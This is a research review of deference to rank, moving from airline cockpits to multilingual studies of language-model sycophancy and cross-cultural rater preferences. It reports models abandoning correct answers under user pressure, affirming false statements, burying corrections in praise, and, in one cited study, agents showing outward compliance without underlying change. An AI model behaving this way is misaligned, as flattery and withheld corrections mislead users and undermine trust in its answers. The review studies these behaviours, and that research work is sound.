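Comparing crashes with flights that ended safely would help solve this problem. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) examined responses to people who spoke up in 45 cockpit transcripts. They found that when others engage with a concern, the crew can build a shared and accurate picture of the danger. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) also analysed 412 incidents and found that listening helped crews recover this picture after losing it, which made the incidents less severe. Safety therefore depends on whether the crew listens as well as on whether the first officer is willing to speak.

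Observers have also watched crews on ordinary flights. Helmreich and colleagues report on about 320 such flights at three airlines. Crews averaged 0.9 errors per flight at one airline and 2.5 at another. Only 6% of the errors were in communication, though the observers would not have counted a doubt that a first officer kept to himself. Captains can also stay silent with their first officers. In one case, a captain noticed that the first officer was running through a checklist from memory, against the rules, but said nothing, and the first officer then forgot to retract the landing gear.

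Differences between airlines may matter as much as differences between countries. In another comparison by Helmreich and colleagues, 68% of pilots at one airline believed management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19% at another. Pilots who expect no response have a reason to keep quiet, whatever they think of hierarchy. Knoll and colleagues found this kind of resigned silence in other workplaces.

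Pilots in low power distance countries do not always speak freely either. In a survey summarized by the Flight Safety Foundation, 80% of pilots agreed that captains encourage crews to speak up about captains' decisions. But Perkins, in a doctoral dissertation based on data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a leading American airline, found a need for training to reduce "self-silencing".

The attitude surveys and the accident transcripts both show a relation with national power distance, but none of these studies measured pilots' attitudes to hierarchy and then recorded how the same pilots behaved in flight. It is still uncertain how much less a first officer who scores high on the Command Scale would say to a captain than one who scores low.

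A simulator experiment could test this, and one has already tested the influence of a captain's rank. The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach* describes how participants first decided alone, in increasingly risky situations, whether to land or to go around (break off the landing and climb away). They then made similar decisions as first officers to a real Air France captain, who met them in uniform. According to Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, participants took longer to oppose the captain than to agree with him.

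The study had only 17 participants, all men with almost no flying experience, so the gap in status between them and the captain was much wider than in a normal crew. Even so, most of them insisted on landing at least once after learning that the captain had called for a go-around in the most dangerous situations. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence.

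## Tests of whether language models defer differently in different languages

Language models learn from text, including emails, novels and forum posts in which people disagree with their superiors or subordinates. If power distance affects how people write when they disagree, models may reproduce the pattern. They should then defer to users more in the languages of high power distance societies, such as Hindi or Chinese, than in German or English.

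Models can reproduce what people report about hierarchy. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) had models answer Hofstede's newest questionnaire for various cultures. Their power distance scores were close to those of real people, and were lower for democratic countries than for undemocratic ones. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) asked models, in Chinese, the questionnaire's item on fear of contradicting a boss. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models' answers to surveys of values were less like Americans' when the questions were in Chinese.

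A model that describes a norm correctly doesn't necessarily follow it. Hofstede's scores are widely available online, so a model could repeat that Chinese employees fear contradicting their bosses and still tell a Chinese user flatly that he is wrong. Testing whether models defer differently in different languages requires giving them something to disagree with in several languages.

Such tests can measure two kinds of sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between "substantive" and "social" sycophancy. In the substantive kind, a model's judgment shifts toward the user's, as when an engineer drops her objection. The social kind, which includes praise and indirectness, can leave the judgment unchanged, as when the engineer still objects but surrounds the objection with compliments.

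### Correcting students and professors in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined both kinds in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria. The researchers created 537 false statements per language, such as "Beijing is the capital of Japan", by filling in wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. They put these to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three types of request. In the first, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for related search terms or resources. In the third, a professor asked for related academic papers.

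The students and professors didn't ask whether the statement was true, so the model had to raise the problem unprompted, as a junior engineer has to in a meeting. A second model marked four kinds of phrase in the answers: explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise, and confirmation that the statement is right. Two native speakers of each language labelled 200 lines by hand. The second model's labels mostly matched theirs, though agreement was generally lowest for indirect pushback.

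Across all languages, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors. They mixed pushback with affirmation in 29.4% of all answers, or nearly half of those containing pushback, and usually affirmed first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its answers. Most of the models objected less often to a statement in these users' requests than when asked directly whether it was true, so lack of knowledge can't explain all the missing corrections.

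In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers that pushed back did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models also gave explicit refutations less often in these languages than in English. The researchers noted that this fits a common distinction between "high-context" cultures, where people leave more unsaid, and "low-context" ones such as Germany and the United States.

Praise matched cultural norms less closely. Five of the seven models praised the user's statement most in Hindi, but sociolinguists report that compliments are common in American English and that people in South and East Asia praise more sparingly. If the models had copied how Hindi speakers talk to each other, they should have praised less in Hindi than in English. However, the praise category is broad and includes calling a statement "very important", which may be little more than a routine opening.

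The comparison between students and professors comes closest to testing rank, although professors also know more than students, so the models may have been giving weight to expertise instead. If models had absorbed power distance, being a professor should protect a user from correction more in Hindi, the language of a more hierarchical society, than in German. But the authority of the user and of the statement's source had similar effects in all five languages. For example, models objected less to a statement from a textbook than to the same statement from a friend.

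### Whether readers notice the correction

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes sycophancy research for not testing how people perceive the models' answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested this with 300 paid online participants, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. It left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models did not consistently write natural-sounding answers in those languages.

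Participants rated the accuracy of each of five false statements from 1 to 5. After each rating, they read a model's answer to a student who had mentioned the statement, picked the three best search terms from the answer, and rated the statement again. Picking search terms disguised the purpose of the study and made participants read roughly as a student would. Each participant was randomly assigned to see answers with explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

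Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the statements, and even that often failed:

| Ratings that called the false statement inaccurate after reading | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

The length of the answers probably made corrections easy to miss. Models' answers to students and professors averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained any pushback.

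Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly lowered belief. This is weak evidence that people who are used to indirect speech are better at catching hints, because indirect pushback without affirmation should then have worked too, and it had no reliable effect. The result may well be chance, since there were only about 25 people per condition in each language. The languages are also hard to compare because the statements differed, and the Chinese speakers were better educated and could live in any country.

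The researchers also tried a simple fix, making each answer begin with "Wait a minute". The reasoning that the two Qwen 3.5 models produced before answering contained the word "wait" more than 95% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these two models were the least affected by how the user asked. In samples of 500 requests per model and language, adding the phrase in either English or the language of the request increased pushback. Some praise and hedging remained, and some of the extra objections were to true statements. If a reminder to check is enough to produce a correction, the models were probably failing to check the statement rather than holding back out of something like respect.

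### Giving way under pressure

A model can also give the right answer and then abandon it when the user objects. Pokharel and Agrawal tested this in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT 5.4 mini in six languages. Each model first answered 100 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The user then pressured the model in one of four ways: telling it that it was wrong and should reconsider, claiming that most people disagreed, questioning the answer, or making an emotional appeal. The user never suggested a different answer.

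Pokharel and Agrawal used the term "true sycophancy" only when a model changed an answer that was initially correct. When the initial answer was wrong, they called the change "uninformed deference". Without this distinction, a model that has little knowledge in some language could appear sycophantic when its answers are only guesses. For each language, the table shows the rate of true sycophancy among trials with a correct initial answer, averaged over the two tests, and Hofstede's power distance score for one country where people speak that language.

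| Language | Power distance index | Llama | Qwen | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 (United States) | 60% | 63% | 25% |
| Japanese | 54 (Japan) | 49% | 18% | 26% |
| Spanish | 57 (Spain) | 57% | 35% | 16% |
| French | 68 (France) | 54% | 49% | 23% |
| Chinese | 80 (China) | 55% | 27% | 24% |
| Russian | 93 (Russia) | 63% | 42% | 19% |

The rates don't follow power distance. Across the six languages, the correlation between the two is positive for Llama (about 0.3) and negative for Qwen (about −0.3) and GPT (about −0.4). With so few languages, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be statistically significant.

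On TruthfulQA, Qwen abandoned a right answer in 180 of 280 trials in English and 25 of 240 in Japanese. Poor knowledge can't be the reason, because Qwen answered most accurately in English. Pokharel and Agrawal report that Ranaldi and Pucci, who studied eleven languages, had partly seen the same combination of high accuracy and high sycophancy in Qwen. GPT gave way much less often, averaging 21% on one test and 23% on the other, with individual languages ranging from 14% to 30%.

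GPT gave up right answers most often when a user bluntly said it was wrong and told it to reconsider. This happened 39% of the time on one test and 48% on the other, compared with 13% to 18% under the other kinds of pressure. This is the closest the study comes to an order from a boss, but the user claimed no rank. The rates for each kind of pressure combine all six languages, so they can't show whether bluntness works better in some languages than in others.

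Llama often didn't know the answer to begin with, and uninformed deference made up 41% to 42% of its trials. Across the three models, 40% to 45% of such changes led to the right answer, so giving way to a user who expresses doubt isn't always a fault.

### Agreement that appears in one language only

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, used opinions instead of facts. They took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, and presented them in six languages to three small models from 2024. They told the model that one of the user's friends held the opinion, then asked whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The table shows how often each model agreed.

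| Language | Power distance index | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 (United States) | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Spanish | 57 (Spain) | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| Portuguese | 63 (Portugal) | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| French | 68 (France) | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Chinese | 80 (China) | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| Arabic | 80 (Arab countries) | 21% | 45% | 36% |

Aldahlawi and colleagues also counted the opinions that a model agreed with in only one language, which they called "language-exclusive sycophancy". They found 35 for Claude, 109 for Gemini and 118 for GPT. The language was Arabic for 28 of Claude's and 74 of GPT's, while for Gemini it was most often Chinese, with 51.

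These results somewhat support the prediction. With the three models combined, agreement correlates with power distance at about 0.7, or 0.6 if Brazil's score (69) replaces Portugal's. With six languages, this could still be chance, and Spain and Portugal don't fit the pattern. They have similar scores, yet the models agreed with 21% of opinions in Spanish and 6% in Portuguese.

It is also doubtful whether the prompts measured deference. The user reported a friend's opinion without endorsing it, so a model that agreed was not necessarily siding with the user. It may have expressed views that are common in text in the prompt's language. The opinions that drew agreement only in Arabic were mostly against feminism and abortion, which fits that explanation. However, GPT-4o mini disagreed with none of the 353 opinions in either Arabic or Spanish, even though the set included opposing views on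 the same subjects. That looks more like a general reluctance to disagree, and one not limited to Arabic.

### Conflicting results for Hindi and other languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* cites two earlier studies as suggesting that models are more sycophantic outside English, but also cites one that found models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, which covered 38 languages and six models whose weights anyone can download. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed, then calculated which one the model gave the higher probability. The table gives the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply was more probable.

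| Model | 19 languages with plenty of training text | 14 languages with less | 5 languages with almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 21% | 20% | 57% |

All six models favoured agreement most in the five languages with the least text (Assamese, Odia, Khmer, Lao and Burmese). The method could explain part of the rise. A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, so rates will drift toward 50% as models understand less. In the examples Shah and colleagues give, the agreeing replies also repeat many of the user's words, which makes them easier to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of these languages several models favoured agreement with harmful prompts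 more than 70% of the time.

Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report the contrary result for Hindi in *Safer in Translation?*. They translated 500 questions into five Indian languages. A language model had written the questions in the style of patients, and each contained a false assumption about cancer. GPT-4o corrected the assumption in 84.5% of the Hindi questions and 5.8% of the English ones.

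A gap that wide is hard to believe. Palnitkar and colleagues did not run the English questions themselves but copied the figures from the paper that introduced them, and they warned that the two sets are not directly comparable. The original questions were also deliberately difficult, and their creators had used a language model's answers to develop them. If they kept the English wordings that a model got wrong, a translation might be easier just because it is worded differently. The study is better evidence about differences among Indian languages, which it tested in the same way. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 47.5% of the assumptions in Hindi but only 10.0% in Tamil, a difference that power distance scores can't explain because India has a single score.

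*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), the other study cited as evidence of more sycophancy outside English, tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Its main result on sycophancy is that ten of the models were significantly worse, by up to 15%, at rejecting false claims when the user sounded confident. A confident tone can signal rank, but it can also signal knowledge, and people of any rank can sound confident.

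### Why a model might agree more in some languages

Even a clear difference between languages wouldn't show that a model had absorbed a culture's respect for rank. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the model may know less in some languages. A model that can't tell in Yoruba whether a claim about chemistry is true has no basis for objecting to it. Pokharel and Agrawal address this by separately analyzing questions the model first got right. Considerable differences between languages remained, especially for Qwen, but all six languages they tested have plenty of text available.

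Another cause is that most safety training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests and resist false claims, is in English. *IndicSafe* (2026) points out that 12 major Indian languages together have more than 1.2 billion native speakers but comparatively little good digital text and few safety tests. A model may therefore have learned to object in English but not in Telugu.

Shah and colleagues' results give this some support. Eleven of the 14 languages in their middle group are South Asian. In that group, Mistral favoured agreement 53% of the time, while Sarvam-M, whose developers trained it for Indian languages, favoured it 20% of the time. The languages, prompts and speakers' attitudes to hierarchy were the same for both, so the difference must come from the models. Shah and colleagues attribute much of it to how models split words into fragments, called tokens. Models tend to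 split words into more tokens in languages they cover poorly, and the general-purpose models agreed more often in languages with more tokens per word. But these languages usually also have little training text, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

A shortage of training text doesn't explain everything either. An enormous amount of text exists in Chinese, yet the models in *Pushback in a Haystack* mostly corrected Chinese users indirectly.

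Translation can also create differences. Hindi speakers on that team found that the supposedly human translation of the exam questions contained ungrammatical sentences and read like archaic machine translation, so they replaced it with one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the study by Aldahlawi and colleagues, GPT-4o translated all the prompts, and the Spanish version of their sample prompt lacks the sentence asking for the model's stance. If many Spanish prompts had the same gap, the models were answering a slightly different question in Spanish.

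Translation can also change how answers are labelled. For *Pushback in a Haystack*, an English-speaking annotator labelled English translations of the answers, and native speakers then corrected the labels. Both German annotators refused to count words such as "bildhaft" (vivid) as praise, so someone who read only the translations would have found the German answers more flattering than Germans do.

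Politeness conventions are the alternative explanation closest to the original prediction. Writers may soften a correction because that is how people correct anyone in that language, whatever the other person's rank. A model trained on their text would then hedge with students and professors alike, which is roughly what the researchers found. The language in which the models reason may also contribute. More than 98% of their visible reasoning was in English regardless of the language of the request, except for Mistral Small 4, which reasoned in Hindi, German or Chinese when the user wrote in those languages. For most of the models, the decision to object may therefore be made largely in English, and the conventions of the user's language may affect only the wording of the answer. Nobody has tested this directly. The preferences of the people who rate answers during training are another possible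 cause.

### What remains of a link with power distance

The indirect corrections in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba are the best evidence for a cultural pattern. All three languages are spoken in places with high power distance (West Africa scores 77, about the same as India and China), while the United States and Germany score much lower. But a random choice of three of the five languages would pick these three one time in ten. The same places also score low on individualism, and researchers usually describe them as high-context. Either difference could explain the wording as well as power distance could.

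*Alignment Backfire* (2026) is one of the few studies to test power distance scores directly, using 16 languages. It gave groups of AI agents an added safety instruction and measured "dissociation", its term for, roughly, outward compliance without a matching underlying change. The correlation between a country's power distance and the strength of this response was 0.47 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.79). The paper took this as support for its hypothesis because it regarded the instruction as a kind of authority. However, the interval includes zero, and following a standing instruction is closer to obedience than to accepting a user's opinion.

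Matching languages to countries is also a crude method. English is an official language of India (power distance score 77) as well as the main language of Britain (35), and most Spanish speakers live outside Spain. Replacing Spain's score (57) with Mexico's (81) would move Spanish from near the bottom of the list to near the top. If a model is trained on text from all these places, neither its English nor its Spanish text reflects a single national culture.

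The tests show no consistent relation between power distance and whether a model gives up a correct answer. The developer and the training data make a much larger difference. The wording of models' objections in five languages follows a pattern that fits power distance, but it fits ordinary politeness at least as well.

### Varying the user's rank, nationality or form of address

A more direct way to study rank than comparing languages is to keep the language fixed and change what the model is told about the other party. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) did this by giving pairs of models roles such as senior expert and junior trainee and measuring how often they deferred, with 500 trials per condition. The study used only Western workplace roles and English prompts, and lists both as limitations. Repeating it in Hindi with Indian job titles would test the prediction better than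 most of the multilingual studies do.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) mentions an earlier test that varied the user's background instead of the language and found models especially sycophantic toward users presented as Hispanic. Hispanic is an ethnic category, not a nationality, and the difference could reflect stereotypes about Hispanic people as easily as their actual behavior.

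Klem and Peters compared three American models with the Chinese model DeepSeek, partly because social norms differ between the two countries. In one test they gave each model both sides of a personal quarrel, in separate conversations, and counted how often it told both parties that they had done nothing wrong. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface that developers use, but in 43% through its consumer app. A difference that large within one model makes it risky to attribute a model's behaviour to its country of origin. The difference also matters for studies of language, because most tests of sycophancy use the programming interface, which most users don't use.

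Honorifics, the forms of address and grammar that mark a person's standing, could provide a good test of deference. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), which studies how the politeness of a prompt affects models' performance in several languages, describes Japanese's elaborate honorific system, *keigo*. In *The Honorific Effect* (2024), ChatGPT 3.5 gave relatively long explanations of physics, averaging about 325 characters, with "-senpai", a form of address for someone senior at school or work. So models respond to honorifics, but the length of an explanation doesn't measure deference.

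A test of deference could present the same false statement in Japanese several times, changing only the honorifics to mark the user as senior, equal or junior to the assistant. Since the facts, the language and the amount of training text would stay the same, rank would be the likely reason if the model corrected the senior user less often. Comparing this effect with the effect of job titles in German or English would show whether rank matters more in Japanese, provided the titles and the honorifics mark similar differences in standing.

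## Whether raters in different cultures reward agreement differently

Nearly all research on deference looks at subordinates, such as employees who keep quiet in meetings or first officers who only hint at a problem. But someone who uses or rates an AI system is in the boss's position, giving the instructions and judging the result. Evidence that employees in India defer to their managers doesn't show whether the managers like it. The relevant workplace evidence is therefore about how bosses in different cultures judge people who agree with them and people who object.

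### How bosses judge dissent

There is little evidence on whether raters in different cultures reward agreement differently. In *Moderating Role of Individual Cultural Differences on Supervisory Rating of Employee Performance*, Rakthin (2015) reviewed research on how supervisors rate employees who speak up and noted that it had neglected the effect of the supervisor's own culture.

The closest findings come from studies with other aims. Guzman and Fu found that subordinates spoke up most to leaders with low power distance values, perhaps because leaders who believe in hierarchy react badly to objections. But they measured how much subordinates spoke, not how leaders rated them for it. Smith, Peterson and Schwartz surveyed managers in 47 countries and found that those in high power distance countries relied more on rules and their own bosses, relative to their own experience and their subordinates.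 This suggests that these managers give subordinates' opinions less weight, though they may not resent hearing them.

It isn't obvious which result to expect. A boss who is used to obedience may take an objection as insubordination, but one whose rank nobody questions may feel less threatened and judge the objection on its merits.

Power distance is also hard to apply here because it describes how the *less* powerful regard inequality. Many raters have been subordinates for longer than they have been bosses. They might expect an assistant to be as polite as they have had to be, or they might be as tired of hierarchy as GLOBE's managers in unequal societies seemed to be.

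An AI system also differs from a human subordinate in ways that could make culture matter less. Du and colleagues point out that conversations with AI systems usually have no witnesses. A manager loses face when a junior engineer contradicts them in front of the team, but a user doesn't when a chatbot corrects them at home. A chatbot also isn't competing for the user's job, as a subordinate might be.

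Du and colleagues suggest that collectivist settings may encourage sycophancy because people there value agreement as a sign of loyalty, whereas people in individualist settings are more sensitive to whether praise is authentic. They offer no data for this hypothesis. One reason to doubt it is that agreement from a machine that agrees with everyone is weak evidence of loyalty.

### When the user defers to the AI

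Du and colleagues observe that a user can see the same system as an assistant, an expert, a collaborator or a confidant, and can switch between these from one message to the next. Users therefore don't always act like bosses. For example, someone might tell a chatbot to shorten a letter, then ask it about chest pain and trust the answer as they would a doctor's.

A user who sees the system as a subordinate might resent a correction more in a high power distance country. A user who sees it as an authority should accept the correction more readily there, and mark the answer down less. If both happen, these opposite effects could cancel out in the average rating.

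There is some evidence that people in Asia treat AI as an authority. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that people in Asian countries are more likely to see AI as good for society, and that some researchers have described "AI authority", a tendency to overestimate what AI can do. Kapania and colleagues studied this in India in 2022, in a paper whose title includes the words "AI is 100% right and safe".

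*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Stanford University study that asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about their ideal AI. Each participant read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They then chose between paired descriptions of the AI, one of which gave it more capacity to influence people. The table shows how many chose the more influential AI in four of the nine pairs.

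| Preferred an AI that | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Deals with people on terms made by the AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected to it. Chinese participants rated control 0.49 points lower than European Americans did, and connection 1.20 points higher. Their answers fit the idea that the AI may be a partner or an authority better than the idea that people in high power distance countries want it to be an obedient subordinate. If they wanted a subordinate, the Chinese participants should have cared more about control.

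Ge and colleagues proposed that people in China tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings, and so are more willing to be influenced by them. They did not base this idea on power distance. They also didn't ask participants about agreement or correction, and someone could want an AI with a mind of its own and still enjoy hearing that they are right. The Chinese participants were on average about nine years younger than the European Americans and more often male, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

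### What people ask for and what they choose

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people say they want from an AI and how they rate actual answers. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, described how an AI should behave and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the written descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while 22% asked for politeness and 5% for obedience. Another 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence people's opinions. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness. They had no prior hypothesis about this and did not know how to interpret it. People who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it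 for granted, so the omission doesn't mean they wanted agreement. A regional comparison of requests for obedience would have been more relevant here, but the researchers did not make one.

People don't always choose the kind of answer they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations, and in two of them the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed accurate answers as propaganda. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes the same mismatch and cites evidence that raters can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

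Experiments mostly confirm that people like agreement. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and none of the personal traits tested significantly changed this effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

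*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports, by contrast, that participants liked a chatbot with extra sycophancy no more than the ordinary version, and if anything slightly less. The paper suggests that companies may already have given their models the level of sycophancy that users prefer. If so, people may prefer some agreement to none without wanting ever more of it. A comparison between countries would then need to test several levels of agreement, because raters in two countries could both dislike extreme sycophancy but differ in how much they like moderate agreement.

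Raters may also be rewarding good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 200 people compared replies that told someone he was in the wrong with reworded versions that reached the same verdict but acknowledged his point of view. Rewording raised the rated quality of human-written replies by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, and that of model-written replies by 0.13 points. If raters in one country care more about courtesy, they will choose answers that agree more often when the answers that disagree are curt. Experiments that measure a preference for agreement therefore have to keep the tone constant.

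No published experiment appears to have compared how much people in different countries like sycophantic answers. Some datasets do compare cultures, but they weren't designed to isolate the effect of agreement.

### Raters from several countries

PRISM is the best-known of these datasets. Participants wrote a message on a subject of their choice, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In most conversations the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial, so many of the replies must have agreed or disagreed with the user. But Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score qualities such as factuality, fluency, creativity and safety, and did not ask whether a reply agreed with them.

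Participants' ratings varied by region. Among the 21 models, one version of Llama ranked seven places lower with participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher with those from Africa. These shifts could reflect differences in taste, in the subjects people raised or in who happened to take part. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy, and most regions in PRISM include few countries. Everyone also took part in English.

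Before the conversations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were in an AI. They disagreed most about whether it should reflect their own values, a quality close to agreeing with them. Its importance averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little variation.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and less dominated by English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, choosing the best of four answers each time. About two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same countries chose between model-generated answers that the researchers had selected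 to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People in all five countries varied widely in which values they preferred.

The researchers varied the values in the answers but not whether the answers agreed with the user. A religious answer gives a user who says she is religious both agreement and the values she prefers, so her choice can't show which she wanted.

Their results also suggest that a preference for agreement can be hard to measure from raters' choices. When models produced four answers to the same prompt, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four reflected traditional values, or none reflected an emphasis on security, so raters who preferred such an answer couldn't choose one. Since models mostly corrected Hindi speakers indirectly, Indian raters who compare ordinary Hindi answers may rarely see a blunt correction, and their choices would then reveal little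 about how they would react to one.

Other researchers could use this dataset to study agreement without recruiting anyone. They could select prompts in which the user states an opinion, label each answer by whether it agrees, and compare how often raters in each country choose the answers that agree. Raters explained 44% of the choices in writing, which would help to show whether they preferred an answer because it agreed with them or because it was polite. France and Brazil have almost the same power distance (68 and 69), but France is much more individualist, so comparing them would help to separate the effect of accepting rank from the effect of loyalty to the group.

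Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) came closer to measuring agreement in *CompanionSim*. They recruited 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria to read simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot validated the user, for example by saying that a feeling was normal. In others, it showed other companion-like behaviour, such as telling the user about its sister or calling the user "my darling". These behaviours made the chatbot seem slightly less likable, humanlike and trustworthy, and the effect did not differ significantly between the four countries.

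This is some evidence against large cultural differences in how people react to a supportive chatbot, since power distance is about twice as high in India and West Africa as in the United States and Britain. But the country comparison combined 13 behaviours, only five of which were forms of validation. It also left out conversations in which the chatbot criticized or dismissed what the user said. Such responses lowered all four ratings in the full sample. Participants also read other people's conversations, and it is easier to disapprove of flattery when it's meant for someone else.

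In the main experiment of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talked to a chatbot in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied how warm the chatbot was, and separately whether it had a human name, used emojis and wrote informally. In Brazil, a more humanlike chatbot increased trust and made people more inclined to use it again. In Japan, the informal version without the added warmth reduced trust and made people less inclined to use it again.

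These differences show that people in different countries can react differently to the same chatbot manner. The differences have no obvious relation to power distance, and the researchers described the comparisons between countries as exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. The chatbot also had little to disagree about, because it asked people what they like to cook.

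| Study | People | Countries | What varied | Was agreement with the user isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | The model that answered | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, dataset | 3,603 | 5 | Values in the answers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 15,000 | 5 | Values in the answers | No |
| Ge and colleagues | 348 | 2 | Participants described an ideal AI | No |
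| Anthis and colleagues | 3,646 | 4 | Companion-like behaviour | Partly, as validation |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 2,400 | 6 | Warmth and humanlike design | No |

### Habits of answering questionnaires

Even an experiment that isolated agreement could give misleading results if people in different countries use rating scales differently. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which psychologists call acquiescence. Acquiescence might be more common where power distance is high, because agreeing with a statement can be a small way to defer to whoever wrote it. Collectivism could have the same effect if people consider agreement polite.

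In Smith, Peterson and Schwartz's survey, managers in countries with more power distance had a related habit of rating everything higher. They were rating influences on decisions, so this is a general preference for high numbers rather than a habit of agreeing with statements. It could come from collectivism as easily as from power distance.

The ratings collected by Anthis and colleagues offer slight evidence of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Raters judged how likable and humanlike a chatbot was by placing it between opposite words, such as "unkind" and "kind", but judged trust by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. After adjustment for age, use of AI and other characteristics, Nigerian raters gave higher scores than Americans on all four measures. Indian raters gave higher scores than Americans only for trust, where a habit of agreeing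 would raise them. But Indian raters may simply trust chatbots more without finding them more likable or humanlike.

An invented example shows the problem for research on sycophancy. Raters in two countries score an agreeing and an objecting answer from 1 to 100:

| Country | Agreeing answer | Objecting answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 85 | 81 | 4 |
| N | 62 | 54 | 8 |

Agreement raises scores twice as much in N as in M, by 8 points compared with 4. Raters in M still give the agreeing answer a higher score than raters in N do, because they score everything more generously. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the effect of that generosity, but not every difference in how people use the scale. If people in N use the whole scale while people in M keep to a narrow part of it, the same strength of preference could produce both the 4-point and the 8-point difference.

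Paired comparisons avoid more of this. A rater who must pick one of two answers can't say yes to both, and it doesn't matter whether she would have scored them 85 and 81 or 62 and 54. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's scores are harder to compare between people than rankings would be. They chose scores partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but can't recover scores from rankings.

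A single comparison doesn't show how strongly a rater preferred the chosen answer. A rater may also pick the agreeable answer because approving of it seems courteous, or the blunt one because the researchers seem to be testing for honesty. If these motives differ between countries, the choices will too, even when raters have the same private preferences.

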